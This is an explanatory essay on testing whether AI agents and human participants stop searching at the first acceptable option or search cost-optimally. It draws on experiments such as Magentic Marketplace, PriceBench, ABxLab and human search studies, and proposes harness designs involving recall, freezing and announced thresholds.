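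For a box with a single possible prize, the reservation value is the prize minus the ratio of the cost to the probability of winning, a formula that also appears in *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025). The risky box's reservation value is therefore 100 − 20/0.25 = 20, and the safe box's is X − 20/0.5 = X − 40. These are equal when X is 60, so a person should open the risky box first if X is lower and the safe box first if X is higher.

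Half the participants played under Weitzman's conditions, in which they could keep only a box they had opened. They chose the right box to open first in 74 percent of rounds and made every move correctly in 58 percent. They didn't improve over the 100 rounds.

The 74 percent is only a little better than the roughly two-thirds that someone would have got right by always opening the safe box first. The point at which participants switched boxes is better evidence. Someone who compared the average contents of the boxes would have switched at 50, but Lykopoulos and colleagues estimated that participants switched at 67. They describe this as compatible with a mild taste for risk. So participants responded to the label, and not just by comparing averages, but they made many mistakes.

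Participants opened the risky box first in 31 percent of rounds, close to the optimal rate of about a third. An experimenter who compared only these rates would have missed their mistakes and concluded that people searched almost perfectly.

The other half of the participants could also take the second box without opening it. Their best strategy was always to open the risky box first and, if it was empty, take the safe one unopened. They opened the risky box first in 76 percent of rounds. Allowing participants to take an unopened box can reverse the best order, which is another reason to state plainly whether the agent may take an unopened option.

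The risky box was always Box A and the safe box was always Box B. Both groups saw the same layout, so a preference for Box A can't explain the difference between them. With a language model, however, randomly swapping the letters would be wise.

### First offers in a simulated market

The best-known report of first-acceptable stopping in AI agents is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a market where some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives order proposals and pays for one.

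The customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacked any of these was worth nothing. A complete order was worth twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. The shopping agent knew the average price and had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100 percent of the time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

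A second test makes this more plausible. When the search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently had no general preference for the first item on a list, so its acting on the first offer to arrive does look like a decision to stop.

Whether this behavior was first-acceptable stopping depends on what the agents expected to gain by waiting and what they expected waiting to cost. Suppose prices for a customer's order are spread evenly between $16 and $24, and the agent has an offer at $20. The next suitable offer would save $1 on average. If only one business in three can meet every requirement, the expected saving from the next offer falls to about 33 cents. On a literal reading of the payoff, which included no charge for waiting, a cost-optimal agent would have waited even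 for 33 cents.

But the agents knew only the average price, not how much prices varied. An agent that expected every restaurant to charge about $20 had little reason to wait. If the businesses in the proposal test were identical, as they were in the list test, there was nothing to gain by waiting. The agents may also have treated each extra turn as a cost, or doubted that another offer would come. Any of these would make an early purchase cost-optimal.

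The order in which offers arrive may also reflect the agent's own choices, because the agent decides whom to message. If it contacts the most promising business first, it will tend to receive the offer it prefers first. It would then accept many first offers for the same reason that an agent following Weitzman's rule often stops early.

The test should also check whether the agent rejects unacceptable offers. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer should refuse one that is too expensive or lacks the required outdoor seating, while an agent that takes the first offer regardless would accept it. Some evidence suggests that the better agents considered quality. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the three best-matching businesses directly, they came close to the best possible result for customers and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement,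 which would be hard to do by taking whatever came first.

Other results suggest that some agents had very low standards or checked offers badly. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results talked to more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them. Agents with a strict fixed standard should have rejected such offers.

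The marketplace could test the two rules if the harness held the businesses' replies, released them one at a time in random order, charged a fee for each further offer, and told the agent how prices are distributed. If suitable offers are spread evenly between $16 and $24, a cost-optimal agent should accept anything up to $18 when the fee is 25 cents and anything up to $20 when it is $1. The experimenter would then set the first offer at $19. An agent that accepts it at both fees, but refuses a first offer of $23, has a price limit but doesn't adjust it to the fee.

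### When the agent just likes the first position

Some language models favour options in a particular position, regardless of their value. In a sequential task, a preference for the first position looks like early stopping.

Suppose an agent searches with a threshold of 80, except that in 30 percent of episodes it takes the first option regardless of its value. It will stop at the first inspection in 44 percent of episodes rather than 20 percent. An experimenter who looked only at this rate would infer a threshold of 56 and might conclude that the agent has low standards or assigns a high cost to inspections.

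Sandorf and colleagues model a person who goes through the options in order and is more likely to accept an option the further its value is above a threshold. As the threshold falls without limit, the model approaches a rule of always taking the first option. An extremely low standard therefore leads to the same choices as a habit of taking whatever is listed first.

A habit of choosing the first option is easier to see when there is nothing to inspect. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to book hotel rooms in New York. The prompt displayed all the hotels at once, with their prices, ratings and other features, and each model saw every task with the hotels in two different orders. Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. They had all the information in the prompt, so they can't have chosen the first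 hotel to avoid inspecting the others.

All five are small open models. Larger models had weaker preferences, which were not always for the first position. Several Qwen3 models chose the first-listed hotel only about 20 percent of the time. In lists of five hotels, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first one 61 percent of the time, while the models that responded to prices and ratings chose it 2 to 10 percent of the time.

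Stronger models can also favour a position when they open pages one after another. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in an online shop using ABxLab, their system for altering web pages before an agent sees them. Each agent had two products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. When the products had the same rating and price, order affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, and 12 of these favoured the product they viewed second.

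With matched products, viewing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 50.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 Nano instead chose the product it viewed first more often, by about 90 points. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant effect. People who chose between the original, unmatched products favoured the first by 4 points, which was also not significant.

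Early stopping is a poor explanation for most of these results, because the agents were told to visit every tab and generally did. A preference for the second product is also the opposite of what early stopping would produce. GPT-4.1 Nano is less clear, because it hardly responded to prices or ratings. It may have tended to take the first product, or had a standard so low that every product met it. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because the paired products had similar prices and ratings. Putting an obviously bad product first would have helped distinguish them.

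A preference for the most recent option can be mistaken for satisficing, since one sign of satisficing is that the agent takes the last option it inspected. An agent that always opens three options and then favours the latest will often choose the last one without applying any standard.

For most models, the order also mattered more when the products were hard to tell apart. For Claude Sonnet 4, viewing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 9.2 points with the original pairs, which was not significant, but by 38.3 points when the ratings matched. A test with options scored 34 and 93 may therefore miss a strong preference for a position that appears when the scores are 84 and 88.

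### Showing all the values at once

To check whether the agent tends to choose by position, the experimenter can show it the same options in random order, with all the values visible from the start. For example, the agent could see four suppliers with scores of 12, 84, 88 and 96 and choose one, with no inspections or costs.

An agent that often takes the 12 when it comes first tends to choose by position, so we shouldn't interpret its early stops in the search task as evidence of a stopping rule. If the agent takes the first score above 80, it is applying a fixed standard as it reads, even though there is no penalty for comparing all four. If it takes the 96 wherever that score appears, it can compare the options and has no strong preference for a position, so any effect of order in the search task probably comes from the search itself.

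The agent also sees the values over several turns in the search task, rather than in a single list as in this control. A second control, similar to the ABxLab experiment, makes the agent open all four data sheets one at a time before choosing. If the agent picks the 96 from the single list but favours the last supplier in the second control, the preference comes from seeing the options in sequence.

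Agents with a very strong habit of choosing by position are probably not worth testing further. Kireyev excluded from the analysis of prices and quality the five models that mostly took the first hotel. For milder preferences, showing each pair of hotels in both orders cancelled out any constant preference for one position.

In a search task, reversing the list cancels the preference less cleanly, because the order also changes what the agent sees before it stops. Putting the same value in several positions is simpler. An agent with a threshold of 80 and a habit of taking the first option will sometimes accept a 70 in first place but never in second or third, so the experimenter can estimate the threshold from the later positions alone. Some people read lists from top to bottom while others jump around, and Caplin, Dean and Martin found that search order changes with the task. "First" should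 therefore mean the first option the agent opened, not the one at the top of the page.

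## Allowing or forbidding a return to earlier options

The formula for the reservation value assumes recall, meaning that an agent that keeps searching can still take the best option it has already found. Some software works this way. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), for example, treats every answer a program has sampled from a language model as still available. But a flat that someone turns down goes to another tenant, and a house seller who refuses a bid may never hear from the bidder again. In *Recall Searching with and without Recall*, Di Cagno, Neugebauer and colleagues (2014) explain that "no recall" means the earlier options are gone, not that the searcher has forgotten them.

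In the running example, recall makes no difference to either rule. An agent that turns down an option and can't go back has to start over. Starting over is worth 80 points on average, so the agent's threshold is 80, the same as with recall. An agent with a fixed aspiration level doesn't consider what comes next, so its threshold doesn't change either. Neither agent would go back even if it could, because any option it rejected would still be below its threshold.

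That changes when the number of options is limited.

### When the options run out

Suppose there are only four options, each inspection costs 2 points, and the agent can't return to an earlier option. If it turns down the third option, it can expect a net 48 points from the last one, which is worth 50 on average and costs 2 to inspect. The agent should therefore accept a third option worth 48 or more.

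We can work backwards from there. If continuing after the next option is worth v, the agent gets the higher of that option and v, which averages 50 + v²/200. With two options left, the threshold is therefore 50 + 48²/200 − 2 = 59.5. With three left, the same calculation gives 65.7.

| Options left | Cost-optimal threshold with recall | Cost-optimal threshold without recall | Fixed aspiration level, with or without recall |
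|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 65.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 59.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 48 | 80 |

With recall, the threshold stays at 80 however many options remain, because the agent risks only the cost of the next inspection. Marcu and Noussair (2022) note in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option* that the best threshold for an unlimited search without recall is also the best for a limited search with recall.

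Without recall, the threshold falls mostly at the very end. It is still about 77 with nine options left, so anyone testing with a long list would have to look at the last few options.

Over four options, a cost-optimal agent inspects 2.95 on average when it can return to earlier options (recall) and 2.24 when it cannot. An agent with a fixed acceptance level of 80 inspects 2.95 in both cases, assuming it takes an available option when none meets that level. Without recall, keeping to the fixed level loses the agent about 6 points per episode, or about 22 if it leaves with nothing rather than take a poor last option. The instructions should therefore state that the agent may take the last option whatever it is worth.

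A planted option makes the difference visible in a single decision. Suppose the first three options are worth 34, 41 and 55. With recall, a cost-optimal agent opens the fourth and goes back to the 55 if the fourth is worse. Without recall, it takes the 55. An agent with a fixed acceptance level makes the same choice in both conditions. The value of 55 also makes the two mistakes about equally large. Taking the 55 with recall loses about 8 points on average, and turning it down without recall loses 7.

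The experimenter needs to test the agent both with and without recall, because it may accept a mediocre option late in the search for reasons unrelated to recall. In the earlier example, the agent with the adapting aspiration level has lowered it to 49 by the third option, so it takes the 55 in both conditions. Another agent might become less choosy as the end of the list approaches, much as agents timed their answers to the deadline in tests by Zhang and colleagues. That agent should become less choosy whether or not it can go back.

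### A return that no fixed standard explains

When four options look identical in advance, going back to an earlier one does not show that an agent is searching cost-optimally. An agent with a threshold of 80 finds nothing acceptable in 41 percent of episodes and then has to settle for an option below 80, whichever stopping rule it follows. Options that differ in advance allow a better test, because a cost-optimal agent may go back while some are still unopened.

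Suppose the agent can choose among three suppliers. Supplier A's quality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, B's between 40 and 80, and C's between 30 and 60. At a cost of 2 per inspection, their reservation values are 80, 67.4 and 49. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent inspects A first.

Say A scores 60. That is below B's reservation value, so the agent opens B, which scores 50. Only C is left, and its reservation value of 49 is below 60. The agent therefore leaves C closed and goes back to A, whose score wasn't high enough to stop at while B was unopened.

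An agent with a fixed level of 60 or lower would have taken A immediately. One with a higher level would have rejected both A and B, and should go on to C.

There is a gap in this argument, though. C can't score more than 60, so an agent with a level of 65 could see that C had no chance of meeting it. It might then give up and settle for A, which is exactly what the cost-optimal agent does. To close the gap, let C score 90 with a probability of 5 percent and 40 otherwise. C's reservation value is now 50, so the cost-optimal agent still leaves it closed. But an agent holding out for 65 has a chance of finding it at C, and if it ignores the cost, it has no reason not to look. (An agent with a level above 80 would never have opened B.)

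Opening C unnecessarily loses only half a point on average, which an agent might reasonably ignore. The experimenter can raise this loss to 3.5 points by deducting 5 points only for opening C.

Two of the other rules can produce the same moves. An agent that always opens two suppliers and takes the better one would go back to A, but it would also open B after A scored 85. An adapting agent could go back to A if its level had fallen to 60 by the time it saw B. A tester can detect the adapting agent by returning every supplier's cost to 2 and raising C's chance of scoring 90 to 15 percent. This raises C's reservation value to 76.7, so the cost-optimal agent opens C straight after A. The adapting agent has no reason to change its behavior if its level depends only on the scores it has found.

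The harness can offer the suppliers in the order A, B, C, which a cost-optimal agent would have chosen in the original version. Fixing the order also allows a comparison with a version in which the agent cannot return to a supplier it has turned down. Without that option, turning down A is worth only about 58 points, so the agent should accept the 60 at once. With random scores, the agent would return to A with C unopened in only about 8 percent of episodes, so it is better to set the 60 and the 50 in advance.

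The agent has to know all three distributions, because an agent that learns during the search can have good reason to return to an earlier option even when the options are alike. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* gives the example of a job seeker who becomes pessimistic after two rejections and stays in their current job.

### People search longer when they can go back

In theory, being able to return to earlier offers shouldn't matter when offers are unlimited, but the economist John Hey reported in *Still Searching* (1987) that it matters to people. When participants knew the distribution of offers and couldn't go back, most behaved as if they had a threshold for accepting an offer. Fewer behaved this way when they could go back. Hey published no significance test of the difference, so Di Cagno and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 participants at the University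 of Magdeburg and added a version in which the search cost varied.

Each person searched five times. Offers followed a bell curve whose average and spread the person knew. Participants could request as many offers as they liked within three minutes, and only one person reached that limit. Half the participants received the best offer they had seen, and the other half received only the latest. Within each half, some paid a price per offer that stayed fixed during a round, and others paid 10, 20, 50 or 100 points, chosen at random.

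The optimal threshold was the same with and without recall. In the first round with a fixed price, for example, offers averaged 600, each one cost 100, and the best policy was to accept anything above about 600. The average number of offers people requested nevertheless differed:

| | With recall | Without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per offer | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Random price per offer | 5.6 | 3.5 |

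The difference between the recall conditions was statistically significant, but it shrank with practice and was no longer significant by the fifth round. People with recall began with thresholds too high, and people without it began with thresholds too low. Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that the first group was too optimistic and the second too afraid of losing a good offer. They also consider formal explanations based on risk aversion, disappointment and the money already spent, but none of these explains why the effect disappears with experience.

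Recall also made people less likely to follow any threshold rule, although this result is less convincing. A search counted as following a threshold if the person stopped at the highest offer so far. A person who stopped at random would pass this test half the time after two offers but only a fifth of the time after five. Searches with recall were longer, so they would have failed the test more often even if people had been equally systematic.

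People without recall accepted offers too early, and with a limited list a cost-optimal agent also accepts sooner without recall than with it. An AI agent that had picked up the human fear of losing a good offer could therefore accept the planted 55 without recall, pass over it with recall, and be mistaken for a cost-optimal agent.

The solution is to repeat the tests with and without recall, using an unlimited supply of options. A cost-optimal agent will then reject the 55 whether or not it can go back, but an agent that gives too much weight to losing an option may still accept it when it can't. A planted 75 would detect a milder form of this bias. A cost-optimal agent's threshold should depend on recall only when options are limited, and the effect should grow as they run out.

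People don't follow this pattern very closely. They seem to have reacted to recall even when it shouldn't have mattered. Di Cagno and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cox and Oaxaca (1996) that limited the number of offers, so recall should have made people search longer. It did, but by less than the theory predicted for someone indifferent to risk.

Practice helps people in other search tasks too. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had people search repeatedly through values drawn from fixed distributions, and they learned to stop almost optimally. An agent that starts every episode in a new conversation gets no such practice, so the fair comparison is probably with a person's first round.

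### Paying to keep an option open

Recall can also have a price. Some airlines let customers hold a fare for a few days for a small fee, and Marcu and Noussair studied how people use such offers. They had 177 University of Arizona students play sellers who received up to four or up to ten bids for an item. Bids were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and each one after the first cost 10 points. Depending on the round, sellers could freeze one bid for 10 points, freeze one for 40, or were not allowed to freeze any. Some participants had no other way to return to a bid, and the rest had a 50 percent chance at each stage that they could take their best earlier one.

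When few bids remain, the best policy has two thresholds. The seller should accept a high bid, freeze a middling one and reject a low one. Earlier in a long sequence, freezing isn't worth the fee, so a single threshold is enough.

The same idea gives another test in the running example without recall. Suppose the agent has one option left to inspect and can pay to freeze the one it has. If freezing costs 1 point, it should freeze anything worth between about 14 and 75. If freezing costs 4 points, the range shrinks to about 28 to 65. A planted 70 therefore separates the rules again. A cost-optimal agent freezes it when the fee is 1 point and takes it when the fee is 4. An agent with a fixed level of 70 or lower takes it at both fees. An agent with a higher level never takes it immediately, though it might freeze it as a fallback.

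The right choice gains only 1.5 points at either fee, so this test needs more episodes than the one with the planted 55. Its advantage is that the agent has to pay the fee to keep an option, and an agent that does so has evidently understood that an option can disappear and that freezing prevents this.

People's use of freezing changed in the directions that Marcu and Noussair predicted, but they froze too rarely. With four bids and no recall, they froze a bid in 38 percent of rounds when it cost 10 points and in 32 percent when it cost 40. The optimal rates were 72 and 40 percent. With ten bids, people's rates fell to 26 and 9 percent. The right to return to a bid is less valuable when many bids are still to come, even though there is more time to use it, because a better bid will probably turn up anyway. The decline is therefore good evidence that people were considering the bids still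 to come.

When the experiment allowed neither recall nor freezing, participants went through an average of 2.25 bids if there were at most four, and 3.52 if there were at most ten. Some of that increase is automatic, because a longer sequence gives an unlucky seller more chances to continue. But a seller who accepted any bid at or above a fixed level, and who averaged 2.25 bids out of four, would average only about 2.6 out of ten. Participants with ten bids were apparently choosier, as the theory predicts, although a mixture of very demanding and very undemanding people could also produce a large increase.

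The optimal average with ten bids was 3.9, so people still stopped a little early. Marcu and Noussair found that, on the whole, neither risk aversion, regret nor a reluctance to write off past costs explained their data better than optimal search did. They did not design the experiment to measure the effect of recall, and the predictions for their two recall conditions were too close to compare.

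### Forbidding recall for an agent that remembers everything

No experiment seems to have varied recall, meaning whether an AI agent can return to earlier options, and the closest experiments had other purposes. In the three-box task of Ding and colleagues, a checked box either contains the prize or is empty, so there is never a second-best option to return to. In their game, Cherep and colleagues varied defaults, suggestions, highlighting and nudges calculated to be optimal, but not recall.

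An experimenter can prevent an agent from returning to earlier options just by making them unavailable in the harness, even though the language model's context still contains every option it has opened. The web-browsing experiment in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) comes close to this. The agent sees one part of a page at a time and can scroll up or down. Its history includes the parts it saw before, so it can compare products across them, but it can click only on what is in view. If the experimenters removed the action for scrolling up, the agent's history would still include the earlier products, but it could no longer choose them.

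In the supplier task, the selection tool should accept only the supplier whose data sheet the agent opened last. The instructions should state this rule before the search starts, for example by saying that a supplier's offer expires when the agent opens another data sheet. If the agent learns the rule only when the tool rejects its choice, it made its earlier decisions on the wrong assumption that it could return to a previous supplier.

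The experimenter should keep the agent's memory the same in both conditions and change only which options it may take. Deleting old scores from the context when a return is forbidden would also change what the agent remembers. Agents that adapt their aspiration level or are learning the distribution need those scores. Deleting them also shortens the context, so later steps take less compute to process. Adding a notepad changes the agent's memory without changing which options it may take. For example, *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, can give an agent a place to record offers and their addresses, which helps it remember them but doesn't determine whether it may still buy them.

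### Checking that the agent knows it can go back

An agent that never returns to an earlier option may be choosing not to, or it may have missed that it can. After every inspection, the harness can print a list of the suppliers that the agent may still choose. The list includes every supplier opened so far if recall is allowed, and only the latest otherwise. It has the same format in both conditions and gives no advice about when to stop.

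The instructions should also state that choosing an earlier supplier deducts no points. If the agent has to reopen a data sheet first, it may expect to lose another 2 points, so that returning to a supplier with a score of 60 would yield only 58. The experimenter can ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, which suppliers it could choose at that moment and what score it would receive for each.

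A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent will act on it, so it helps to add a few episodes in which going back is clearly right. Suppose the agent has opened all four suppliers and found scores of 34, 55, 41 and 12. If it can return to earlier options, it should take the 55 under any sensible rule. An agent that answers the question correctly but takes the 12 may prefer whatever it saw last, as several shopping agents did when they compared two browser tabs.

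It may also have learned never to go back, like the models trained only on recorded WebShop sessions. Permission to return then has no practical effect, so the agent's thresholds could be the same in both conditions even if it weighs costs carefully. The experimenter should run these simple episodes first and exclude from the recall comparison any agent that fails them.

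## Announcing thresholds and asking the agent for its own

The tests so far infer an agent's threshold from the options it takes. The experimenter can also announce a threshold ("a score of 60 is good enough") to see whether the agent adopts it, or ask the agent for the lowest score it would accept. Asking gives the agent's own threshold as a number, which would otherwise take many episodes to estimate.

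### Announcing that 60 is good enough

Suppose we tell the agent in the running example that a score of 60 is good enough, but it still earns the full value of the option it takes, minus 2 points per inspection. The announcement changes neither the cost nor the quality distribution, so a cost-optimal agent keeps its threshold of 80 and inspects five options on average. An agent that adopts the announced standard accepts two in five options, so it inspects only 2.5 on average. The options it takes average 80 points and it loses 5 to inspections, so it nets 75 points, compared with 80 for the cost-optimal agent.

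Planting an option worth 70 points distinguishes the two agents in a single decision. The adopter takes it, which loses 10 points on average, while the cost-optimal agent keeps searching.

A threshold of 90 is worth announcing in other episodes. An agent that adopts it inspects ten options on average, again nets 75, and passes over a planted 85. An agent that only takes the remark as a hint to hurry would stop early after hearing 60 but wouldn't search longer after hearing 90.

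We learn much only if the agent stops at 60, because a cost-optimal searcher wouldn't give up points over a remark. An agent that holds out for 80 may be weighing cost against gain, or it may be keeping a fixed standard it already had.

### When nothing above 60 pays more

The test works only if the payoff keeps rising with an option's value above the announced threshold. Suppose instead that any option worth 60 or more earns 60 points and anything lower earns nothing. Each look has a 40 percent chance of finding an acceptable option, so it is worth 24 points on average to an agent that doesn't have one yet. Once the agent has one, another look is worth nothing. If a look costs less than 24 points, the cost-optimal policy is therefore to take the first acceptable option. All three costs used earlier (0.5, 2 and 8) are below 24, so varying the cost among them would not distinguish the two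 rules.

Simon's house seller, who divides offers into acceptable and unsatisfactory ones, has a payoff with only two values. So do many tests of AI agents, in which an answer is right or wrong, or a program passes or fails its tests. If an agent stops at the first acceptable result in such a task, we learn nothing about whether it maximizes.

A cap on the payoff works slightly differently from a pass mark. If a 55 earns 55 points and everything from 60 upwards earns 60, the cost-optimal threshold is about 55, because gaining up to 5 more points isn't worth another look.

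### Standards and obedience

An agent may also stop at 60 because it takes the announcement as telling it what the user wants. People who call something good enough often mean that they would rather have an answer soon than a better one later. Such an agent acts as if the payoff were flat above 60, which makes stopping there optimal because further search would gain nothing. Its behaviour then reflects how it interprets requests and can't show which stopping rule it follows.

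To reduce this ambiguity, the experimenter can repeat the scoring formula in the instructions right after the announcement. The experimenter can also ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, how much more it would earn from a 90 than from a 60 found at the same inspection. If the agent correctly answers 30 points and still stops at 60, it understands the payoff and is following the announcement anyway.

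The tester can then vary who makes the remark. An agent has some reason to defer to its user, but hardly any to defer to "another buyer with different needs". An agent that adopts 60 only from the user is probably being obedient, while one that adopts it from anybody may have no firm standard, or may be influenced by the number just because it appears in the prompt. To check for that influence, the tester can mention 60 in an irrelevant role, such as the number of pages in a catalogue. Every version of the prompt should still state the quality distribution. Otherwise the remark could suggest that most options are poor, and it would be sensible for the agent to lower its threshold.

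Even a sentence unrelated to the task can change the results. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had language models repair faulty programs under a token limit. In their main experiment, an open coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, attempted each of 136 programs four times per condition. It repaired 53.5 percent when the harness enforced the limit silently and 57.9 percent when the prompt also stated it. These two conditions alone can't show whether the model did better because it knew its budget or because the prompt contained extra text.

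But a third prompt included a placebo, a sentence of similar length describing the task only as part of a batch of automated evaluations. The model repaired 60.7 percent with the placebo, and stating the budget instead made no significant difference.

An announced threshold therefore needs the same kind of control. The experimenter should compare "60 is good enough" with both the original prompt and a neutral sentence of the same length.

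### Telling an agent when to stop

An announced stopping rule can be based on the number of failed searches instead of quality. Zhang and colleagues told agents to stop after a certain number of failed searches. In other conditions, they told agents the price of a search or the number of steps available. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two articles. Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, and an agent had eight actions, including its answer.

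In some episodes the search tool failed completely, returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. The models recognized the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether a failing source's latest result was useful, the models whose judgments they recorded called it useless 97 to 100 percent of the time.

Only two of the four open models partly followed the instruction to answer after five useless results in a row, which meant answering at the sixth action. The other two answered early regardless of what they had found. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 56.5 percent of the questions whose source always failed, typically at the seventh action. This was still a large change, because without the instruction it almost always ran out of actions without answering.

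When told of the eight-action limit, however, the three smaller open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers on a failing source at the last possible action. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which had almost never answered on such a source, now answered most of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B answered only slightly more often than before. Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.05 points per search, with a correct answer worth 1 point. The share of answers given at the last possible action was 53 to 86 percent, so the penalty made little difference to these models.

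Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to respond better. With the price in its prompt, it answered 98.5 percent of the questions on a failing source, and its success rate across all sources rose from 51.8 to 66.3 percent. But it typically answered at the seventh action, regardless of how many useless results it had received in a row. The prompt with the price also stated the limit, and Haiku was never tested with the limit alone, so the price itself may have contributed nothing.

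Doubling the limit gave the clearest evidence of deadline stopping. The table shows how the open models behaved when the source always failed and the prompt stated the limit but no price.

| Model | Typical answering action, limit of 8 | Typical answering action, limit of 16 | Average searches, limit of 8 | Average searches, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 16 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
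| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 16 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 16 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

The three smaller models made about twice as many searches and were no more successful. Qwen3-32B's timing shifted by only one action, so it depended much less on the deadline.

The smaller models' apparent deadline stopping doesn't show that they ignored what they found. If a source returns nothing useful, an agent with a fixed standard of answering only once it has found supporting text never meets that standard, so it too searches until the deadline and then guesses.

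Zhang and colleagues used six kinds of source, five of which returned real results at some point. When its prompt stated the limit of eight, Qwen3-8B averaged 5.8 searches on the source that always failed but only about 3.9 across all six. An agent that waited for the deadline whatever it found would have searched equally long on each. A fixed standard combined with a guess at the deadline fits the results better, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test for one. In the supplier task, the experimenter can tell these two strategies apart by planting a 97 early in some episodes and keeping every option below 50 in others.

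Waiting for the deadline was also often a poor policy. In runs without extra instructions, the smaller models would have been right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they had answered after five useless results. Instead, they made about 2.5 more searches and were right at most 7 percent of the time.

The prompt didn't say how likely a source was to recover, so it is less clear whether an agent should have known this. In a further test, the source recovered after exactly five failures, and a harness that forced an answer at that point cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41 to 20 percent. Even when the prompt states the price of a search, we can't work out the cost-optimal stopping point without knowing what the agent believed about recovery.

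### Making the agent commit to a minimum

The harness can make the agent's threshold binding by asking it to name a minimum value before each inspection. If the next option is worth at least that much, the agent has to take it. Otherwise, the option is gone and the search continues.

Honesty is the best policy under these rules. Suppose the agent would really like to stop at 80 or more. If it names 70, it may get stuck with a 75, although searching on is worth 80 on average. If it names 90, it will lose an 85 that it would have been glad to take. It names its minimum before it sees the value, so it can't gain by naming anything other than its true threshold. (Making rejected options unavailable doesn't change that threshold as long as the supply is unlimited.)

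Under constant conditions, a cost-optimal agent names a threshold of 80 every time when inspections cost 2 points, and 60 every time when they cost 8. An agent with a fixed aspiration level names the same number at both costs. An agent that plans to see six options should name 100 five times and then 0, and a deadline stopper should name 100 until its last step.

*Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property* (Cox and Oaxaca, 1992) used this method with 30 students at the University of Arizona. Each student completed 16 job searches of up to 20 periods each. Wage offers were whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and a student who accepted a wage received it in every remaining period. In the first eight searches, students saw each offer before deciding. In the other eight, they wrote down a binding minimum wage in each period.

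Cox and Oaxaca compared the students' choices with two rules. The first is optimal for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average earnings, and its minimum acceptable wage falls as the last period approaches. The second is a naive rule: accept any wage of 6 or more until the last period, then accept any wage at all. This is very close to stopping at the first acceptable option.

The two rules predicted when the students stopped about equally well. The naive rule was correct for 362 of the 480 stops (75.4 percent) and the risk-neutral optimum for 359 (74.8 percent). But the minimums the students wrote down differed significantly from both rules in all four conditions, which varied the chance of getting an offer and whether students received a subsidy while searching.

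In the running example, search length is a weak test because agents with different thresholds often stop at the same option. Agents with thresholds of 75 and 80 stop at different options only if the first option worth 75 or more is worth less than 80, so they stop at the same option in 80 percent of episodes. Even agents with thresholds of 60 and 80 stop at the same option half the time. If the harness asks the agents for the lowest value they would accept, they name different numbers before the first inspection.

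The students' minimums were consistent with optimal search by people who dislike risk. The only significant deviation was in the first condition, and it disappeared when Cox and Oaxaca left out the late periods in which only one student was still searching.

This part of the result is weaker than it sounds, because the test checked only whether a person's minimum was never higher than the risk-neutral optimum, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people. Someone with a low fixed standard would also pass this test for most of the search. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a fixed standard of 6, but not against every fixed standard.

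### Thresholds that fall when nothing has changed

An agent following either of the two main rules should state the same threshold throughout a search if it knows the distribution, the search cost is constant and the search has no set end. But people change their stated thresholds, and Casner's participants lowered theirs even when they knew the distribution. *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2009) investigates why.

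Students at New York University, 38 in each version of the experiment, waited at a computer for offers that arrived at random moments. A tutorial had first shown them the distribution of offers. Every second of waiting cost a small amount. When an offer arrived, the clock stopped, and the student had to name the lowest amount they would accept before seeing the offer. Each student searched five times in each of three environments.

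The first minimum that students named averaged 102 percent of the optimal value. From one offer to the next within a search, they lowered their minimum 64 percent of the time, left it unchanged 21 percent of the time and raised it 15 percent of the time.

Learning is a poor explanation, because the minimum fell by 2.24 experimental dollars on average during a search but rose by 1.92 at the start of the next one in the same environment. A student who had learned that offers were poor should have started the next search with the lower minimum.

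Brown and colleagues suspected that students lowered their minimums because of either the accumulated cost or the waiting itself. To separate the two, they ran one version with costs but no waiting and another with waiting but no costs. Minimums fell in both, but more than twice as fast in the version with waiting. When students didn't have to wait, they left their minimum unchanged 59 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues conclude that time spent searching becomes more unpleasant as the search goes on.

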